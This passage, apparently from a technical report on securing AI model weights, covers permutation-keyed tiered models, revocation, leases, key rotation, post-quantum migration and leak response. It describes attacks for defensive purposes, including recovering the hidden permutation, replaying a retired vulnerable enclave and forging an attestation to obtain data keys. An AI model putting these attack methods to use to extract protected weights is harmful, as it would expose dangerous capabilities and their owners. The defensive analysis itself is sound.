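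But an attacker may not need to try every permutation. The model's error on ordinary English might reveal when a guess is nearly right, although its recall of biographies doesn't. Both complete arrangements handle English well, so an attacker could make one swap at a time and keep those that lower the error. The tests don't show whether this would work, and El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches for the permutation among the attacks their experiments don't cover.

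The third attack uses the sizes of the weights. Private fine-tuning tends to leave the keyed neurons with smaller weights than their neighbours. El Feghali and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how many neurons were keyed, and picked that many with the smallest weights. About 54 percent of the picks were correct, which is also the F1 score because the number of picks matched the number of keyed neurons. Random picks would do far worse, because the key moves only about 5 percent of the weights.

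Finding the keyed parts doesn't reveal how to pair them, but it narrows the search. With three tiers, the best combined score fell to 41 percent. El Feghali and colleagues suggest training the model to keep the two groups of weights similar in size.

The developer could also reveal the keyed parts by publishing the model both before and after the second stage of training. That stage changes only the weights in S, so anyone could compare the two files and see which weights had changed. The developer should therefore publish only the final version.

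El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof of security, and researchers have broken similar schemes, which is a reason for caution. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which an enclave disguises a model's weights before sending them to an ordinary graphics chip for multiplication. Some of these systems reorder the columns of each weight matrix, and others rescale them or add a mask. Reordering changes a column's position but not its contents, so an attacker who knows which public model the developer started from can look for the most similar column in that model. Zhou and colleagues used this and related clues to extract close copies of models protected by several defences published at leading conferences.

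This attack doesn't transfer directly to a tiered model, because the attacker has no public original. But the swaps in a tiered model also leave the contents of each part unchanged. A head trained in layer 20 but stored in layer 5 of the published file may still resemble the other heads from layer 20. An attacker could use such resemblances to guess which parts were swapped.

### Why a leaked key can't be withdrawn

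If one of the bank's biologists posts the list of swaps online, anyone with a copy of the published weights can apply it in less than a second on suitable hardware. They don't have to contact a key service, and the list still works after the biologist's credential expires.

The developer can't issue a new key for the published copies, because the weights work only in the arrangements it trained. To change the key, it would have to train a new model from scratch, and the published copies would still work with the old key.

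The leaked list doesn't identify the biologist either, because every user in a tier has the same list. An authorised user can also make the swaps, save the result as an ordinary model and pass it on without the key.

The developer could keep the list in its key service and release it only to attested enclaves. This would make a leak less likely, but anyone who extracted the list from a single enclave could unlock every published copy.

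### Choosing between a tiered model and encryption

| | Encrypted checkpoint | Withheld module | Tiered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people without the key have | Ciphertext | A working model without the module | A working model with the private capability hidden in its weights |
| What the key opens | The whole model | The module | One or more tiers |
| Evidence that outsiders can't get in | Decades of public study of AES | The same for an encrypted module | Three failed attacks on a small model |
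| Changing the key | Rewrap the data keys, or re-encrypt | The same, for a smaller file | Train a new model |

Encryption protects much better against someone without the key, but anyone who can decrypt the checkpoint gets every capability in it. Tiered models could in principle remove that limitation. However, a published tiered model is secure only as long as nobody finds the permutation, and the developer can't recall the file if somebody does. El Feghali and colleagues give advanced virology as an example of a capability a developer might restrict. On present evidence, it seems unwise to rely on a tiered model to protect something that dangerous. The developer should leave the capability out of any weights it publishes and keep it in a separate model or module on its own servers.

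A tiered model is more reasonable for commercial features, where a leak would cost money but not endanger anyone. The developer could also combine one with encryption, by encrypting the tiered checkpoint before sending it to the bank and releasing the list of swaps only to the few machines that the biologists use. Technicians who extracted the weights from any other machine would get the public arrangement. If nobody at the bank needs the private capability, the developer can send the checkpoint from before the second stage of training added it.

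## Withdrawing access and responding to a leaked key

When the bank's contract ends or one of its keys leaks, the developer has to take back the bank's access, which is usually called revocation. People use that word for four different acts, so an administrator who has done one of them may believe the job is finished.

### Four kinds of revocation

The developer can refuse to issue new credentials, so the bank's machines can't renew their certificates. It can refuse to release keys again, so a machine that restarts can't load the model. It can end running sessions by stopping machines that already have the weights in memory. It can also make an existing copy of the weights unreadable by destroying every copy of the keys that decrypt it.

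If an administrator disables the bank's credentials on a Friday evening and does nothing else, the bank's 50 machines can keep answering prompts all weekend because they loaded the model weeks earlier.

| Party | Refuse new credentials | Refuse new key releases | End a running session | Make an existing copy unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference fleet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no data key has leaked |
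| Interpretability researchers | Yes | Yes, to the research servers | Yes | They should have no copy |
| Cloud provider | Yes | It never receives keys | It doesn't use the model itself | Yes, if no data key has leaked |
| Bank | Yes | Yes | Only if its machines obey a lease | Only if nobody has extracted a data key |
| Outside evaluator | Yes | It never receives keys | Yes | It has no copy |

Destroying keys makes encrypted copies unreadable, even those the developer can't find. If the bank has lost a backup tape of its shards, the developer can destroy the bank's wrapping key and every copy of its 1,024 data keys, and nobody can then decrypt the terabyte of data on the tape. The developer can do this without affecting other users because the bank's copy has its own data keys. The fleet and the evaluator's test servers share a copy, so destroying its keys would cut off both.

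NIST's current standard, *Recommendation for Key Management*, requires organisations to destroy keys so that nobody can recover them. It warns that ordinary deletion may leave traces, and that a key kept in memory for a long time can become "burned in". It also suggests recording who shares each key, so the developer would know where to look for copies.

None of these measures affects weights that somebody has already decrypted and saved.

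### Leases

The developer can't switch off the bank's machines, but it can limit its approval to programs that stop by themselves when a lease expires. If the program in the bank's enclave doesn't receive a renewal in time, it stops answering and erases the keys and weights, much as in OPAQUE's design.

The length of the lease determines how long the bank can continue after the developer withdraws access. If a machine renews a 24-hour lease one minute before the developer's decision, it can run for another 23 hours and 59 minutes.

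A shorter lease reduces this delay but makes the service depend more on whatever system issues the renewals. Suppose that each server tries to renew when half its lease is left, and that the key service handles renewals:

| Length of lease | Longest use after withdrawal | Key-service failure that stops the first servers | Key-service failure that stops them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
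| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |

The interruption lasts longer than the failure, because servers that have erased their weights must reload a terabyte. The developer could shorten it by having its own servers stop answering when the lease ends but wait another hour before erasing the weights.

Sirraya Labs' little-known specification for leased credentials adds a grace period for network failures. A holder who misses a renewal doesn't lose the credential immediately, but has to contact the issuer before using it again. This wouldn't keep a model running while the key service was down. A grace period that did would lengthen the lease, and a bank could get the extra time by blocking the connection.

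The documentation for Ratify, a small credential project, recommends using short expiry and revocation together, so that a stolen certificate soon stops working even if the revocation system fails.

The bank's machines need the shorter lease because the developer has no other reliable way to stop them. An hour seems reasonable if the bank accepts occasional interruptions. The developer can shut down its own fleet at any time, so the fleet can have a lease of a day or more.

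A lease restricts only the approved program, so someone who has extracted the data keys can use them in a different program that doesn't enforce the deadline. To enforce the deadline, the approved program also needs a clock that the bank can't set back.

### Replacing keys after a leak

Rewrapping leaves the data keys unchanged, so it doesn't help once a data key has leaked. Re-encryption gives each shard a new data key, but only in the copies the developer replaces.

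| What the thief has | Does rewrapping help? | Does re-encryption help? |
|---|---|---|
| A version key, but no wrapped data keys | Yes, if the developer deletes every old wrapped key | Yes, if it deletes every old wrapped key or old shard |
| A data key, but no encrypted shard | No | Yes, if it deletes every old copy of the shard |
| A data key and the matching shard | No | No |

After a leak, NIST requires an organisation to stop encrypting with the key but allows controlled use for decryption. The developer can therefore use the old data key to read the shard one last time before re-encrypting it. NIST also says everyone who shares a revoked key needs to be told. The notice should identify the key and include the time of revocation and, where appropriate, the reason.

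The replacement key has to be independent of the leaked one. NIST forbids federal systems to replace a key with one computed from it, because a thief who has the old key and knows the method can compute every later key. A developer that derives keys can make a similar mistake by reusing the same parent key and label, which produces the leaked key again. A new label is enough if only the derived key leaked, but the developer needs a new random parent key if the parent leaked.

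NIST calls an undetected leak the worst kind, so the developer should also replace keys on a schedule. NIST suggests using a wrapping key for up to two years if it wraps relatively few keys, and for a day or a week if it wraps very many in a short time. It suggests about a year for the parent of derived keys.

Responding to a leaked key also requires a written recovery plan. The plan should list who to notify, who will act and where every key is stored. With 20 versions of the model, the developer has 20,480 data keys to locate, so it should record their locations before a leak occurs.

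### Ciphertext that a thief opens later

A thief may copy encrypted shards without a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, in which the thief waits for a breach of the key service, a weakness in the cipher or a quantum computer.

Suppose a thief copies the fleet's shards and wrapped data keys in 2027. The developer re-encrypts the checkpoint in 2028 but keeps the old version key in a backup. If the thief steals that backup in 2029, he can unwrap the old data keys and read the shards he copied in 2027. The developer could have prevented this by destroying the old version key, and every old data key, once no server needed them.

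A powerful enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key. Nobody is known to have such a machine, but one may appear in the coming decade, according to the White House memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). AES and HMAC are much less vulnerable. In its draft plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2024), NIST doesn't expect to replace either.

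The weak point is therefore the delivery of the keys. In an attested launch, the key service encrypts the data keys with the enclave's temporary public key and sends them over an encrypted connection. A thief who recorded that traffic and copied the shards could one day recover the data keys with a quantum computer, then use them to decrypt the weights. NIST's draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) says that keys sent under an algorithm that is later broken may have to be treated as compromised. Re-encrypting the stored data afterwards doesn't change this. Data may still be safe if neither it nor its encrypted keys ever crossed a network where someone could have recorded them.

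| Part of the design | Usual method | Replacement under NIST's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted shards | AES-256-GCM | None needed |
| Wrapped keys in the hierarchy | AES-256 | None needed |
| Derived keys and macaroons | HMAC with SHA-256 | None needed |
| Data keys sent to an enclave or customer | RSA or elliptic curves | ML-KEM |
| Connections that carry data keys | Elliptic-curve key exchange | ML-KEM |
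| Signatures on certificates, Biscuit tokens, lists of shard fingerprints and attestations | RSA or elliptic curves | ML-DSA or SLH-DSA |

ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and the other two are signature methods. If the developer protects its version keys with a threshold form of RSA, it has to replace that scheme too.

Key delivery needs post-quantum protection more urgently than signatures do. Moody and colleagues point out that recorded traffic doesn't endanger authentication, because a forged signature is useful only if someone still accepts that type of signature. However, a chip needs post-quantum signatures from the start if it can't change how it checks firmware signatures and may still be in use when quantum computers arrive.

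They also give a rule for deciding when to begin. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years the change will take, and Z the years until a suitable quantum computer exists. The organisation has to start before X + Y exceeds Z. If the weights must stay secret for five years and the change takes four, a quantum computer built in eight years' time would expose the last keys sent under the old system a year too early. A model's commercial value may fade sooner, but a model that can help someone make a weapon stays dangerous.

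A draft NIST plan by Moody and colleagues would deprecate (discourage) the weaker RSA and Diffie–Hellman key sizes after 2030 and disallow all sizes after 2035. NAESB, a standards body for the energy industry, reproduces these dates. NIST's website still listed the plan as a draft in August 2026.

Outside national security systems, Vought sets earlier dates for US federal agencies' most sensitive systems. These should change key establishment by the end of 2030 and signatures in 2031, and the remaining systems should follow by 2035. The memorandum also requires key services and HSMs to support the new algorithms and device attestation to move to them. AI developers don't have to follow this schedule, but it should lead their suppliers to offer suitable products.

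A developer can start with a hybrid key exchange, which derives each connection's key from both an elliptic-curve secret and an ML-KEM secret, so an attacker has to break both. Moody and colleagues warn that the extra complexity brings risks and costs, and they expect most organisations to drop the elliptic-curve part eventually.

### Retired enclaves

An enclave's program can become dangerous after the developer has stopped using it. Suppose auditors find that program 9f3c leaks part of its memory in reply to certain prompts. The developer fixes the bug and adds the new program's measurement, which begins c27e, to the key service's policy. The developer leaves 9f3c in the policy in case the new program crashes and the fleet has to return to the old one.

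An attacker who controls an approved server can now start the old program again. The hardware correctly reports 9f3c, the policy allows it, and the key service releases the data keys. The attacker then uses the known bug to read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The attacker doesn't have to forge anything and can probably get the old program easily, since enclave programs aren't normally secret.

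The basic remedy is to remove old measurements. After a routine update, the developer can wait until every server has updated. After a security flaw, it should remove the old measurement at once and accept that servers without the update can't restart. Servers already running 9f3c still have their keys, so the developer also has to restart them with the new program or let their leases run out.

A minimum version is easier to maintain than a list. If each program contains a signed version number, the policy can accept version 8 or later. Raising the minimum to 9 then excludes every older program, including any that staff have forgotten. The policy should also set minimum versions for the processor and accelerator firmware. Minimum versions don't help with AMD's Milan processors, because an attacker can forge their firmware version.

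Device revocation lists cover individual machines. Chipmakers can publish lists of certificates they no longer trust, and the developer should keep its own list of machines that the bank has sold, lost or failed to guard. In OPAQUE's design, according to Help Net Security, the key service checks the revocation status and freshness of the evidence before releasing a key. The developer must decide what the service does if it can't download a current list. If the service accepts an old list indefinitely, an attacker can keep a revoked machine in use by blocking the download, but if it refuses immediately, a fault at the chipmaker stops every launch. Accepting a list for up to 24 hours might be a sensible compromise.

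If staff restore the key service from last month's backup, they may undo this work by bringing back a policy that still includes 9f3c. To prevent this, the developer can store the latest policy's version number in an HSM and configure the service not to start with an older policy.

The same problem arises when the keys stay inside an enclave and pass from one version of the program to the next. The running program has to refuse any request from an older version, even one with a valid signature.

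An assessor can test all this by starting a retired program on an approved server, requesting the keys to a dummy checkpoint, and confirming that the service refuses.

### What to log

NIST recommends recording every access to a readable key. For each request, the key service should log the time, the credential, the processor's identifier, the measurement, the firmware versions, the keys requested and the result. It should immediately send these entries to a system that the key service's administrators can't alter.

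A thief's request may look valid by itself, so the developer can often detect it only by comparing the key log with other records, such as planned launches, lease renewals and downloads from storage.

### A stolen evaluator token

On 10 March 2027, the test gateway's log shows the token "evaluator-17" in use from two countries at once. One of the evaluator's testers had saved it on a laptop, and someone has copied it. The developer should:

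1. Delete the token's root key from every gateway. This also disables the narrower token that the evaluator made for the chemistry firm.
2. Close open connections and cancel the token's fine-tuning jobs.
3. Work out from the log what the thief received, and delete any models the thief fine-tuned.
4. Issue separate new tokens to the evaluator and the firm, each bound to its holder's private key.

The data keys can stay the same, because the token never gave access to them. The thief keeps any answers and output probabilities already received. If the log records 4,000 complete lists of scores, the thief has too few to reconstruct the model's last layer by the method described earlier, but if it records 12,000, the developer should assume that the layer has leaked.

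The log needs to include each token's caveats as well as its identifier. The evaluator's token and the firm's token have the same identifier, so without the caveats the developer might not know which one the thief copied.

### A leaked key for one pipeline stage

Suppose the fleet uses a key tree, and an engineer discovers that a debugging log has recorded the node key for stage 2. Anyone with that key can derive the 128 keys that wrap the data keys for files 128 to 255. The developer should:

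1. Fix the program and delete the log, because otherwise the replacement key will leak in the same way.
2. Treat all 128 data keys as leaked, since their wrapped copies are stored next to the shards.
3. Generate 128 new data keys and re-encrypt the 125 GB of weights, which would take about eight minutes at the rate estimated earlier.
4. Choose a new random root for the tree and rewrap all 1,024 data keys. The stage's node key can't change by itself, because the root and the path determine it.
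5. Send the new shards to every server that shares this copy, then delete the old shards and wrapped keys from storage and backups.

If the thief hadn't copied the shards by then, the leaked key is useless. But copying 125 GB over a one-gigabit connection takes only 17 minutes, and a thief who copied them in time can permanently read an eighth of the model's layers, which isn't enough to run the model. The leaked key can't open the bank's copy because that copy has different data keys.

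The thief never contacted the key service, so the evidence is in the storage log. A normal launch downloads files 128 to 255 at about the same time as the key service releases the stage 2 key. A download without a matching key release needs an explanation. A log with no unmatched downloads doesn't prove that the files weren't stolen, since an employee of the cloud provider might have copied the disks directly.

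### A forged attestation

Suppose a technician at the bank uses the physical attack described earlier against server 23, one of the 50 approved servers. He extracts its attestation-signing key, forges a report and uses the bank's credential to obtain all 1,024 data keys for the bank's copy.

The signature is valid, so the log entry looks normal except for its timing. Server 23 received data keys at 2:10 on Tuesday morning, but its lease renewals show that it had been running continuously since Sunday. A server that already has the model in memory doesn't need to request the keys again. A more careful technician would wait for a real restart, and the log would then show two releases for one launch.

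The developer should:

1. Stop all key releases for the bank's copy.
2. Put server 23's processor on its own revocation list and ask the chipmaker to revoke the certificate.
3. Refuse to renew the other 49 leases until its own staff have inspected the machines.
4. Search the log for earlier releases to server 23, and treat all of those keys as leaked too.
5. Destroy the bank's remaining keys. If it still wants to supply the bank, it should encrypt a new copy and send it only to machines that have passed inspection.

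The technician probably has the encrypted shards, since they are on the bank's disks. The developer should therefore assume that the whole model has leaked permanently. Re-encrypting the fleet's copy would achieve little, because it contains the same weights. The five steps mainly prevent the technician from getting the next version.

### Keeping the key service offline between launches

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when it is needed. The technician's request at 2:10 on Tuesday would have failed if the key service for the bank's copy had been offline. If the bank restarts its machines once a week and the service is online for 15 minutes each time, an attacker has 13 hours a year to use a forged attestation or a stolen credential, compared with 8,760 hours if the service is always online.

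Staff also know what to expect during those 15 minutes. If the bank has announced that four machines will restart, a fifth request is suspicious, and the service can refuse it.

This arrangement conflicts with hourly leases, which need a system that is always available. The developer can solve this by running two services. One stays online and signs lease renewals but has no access to data keys, and the other holds the keys and stays offline between launches. An attacker who took over the renewal service could extend the bank's leases but couldn't decrypt anything.
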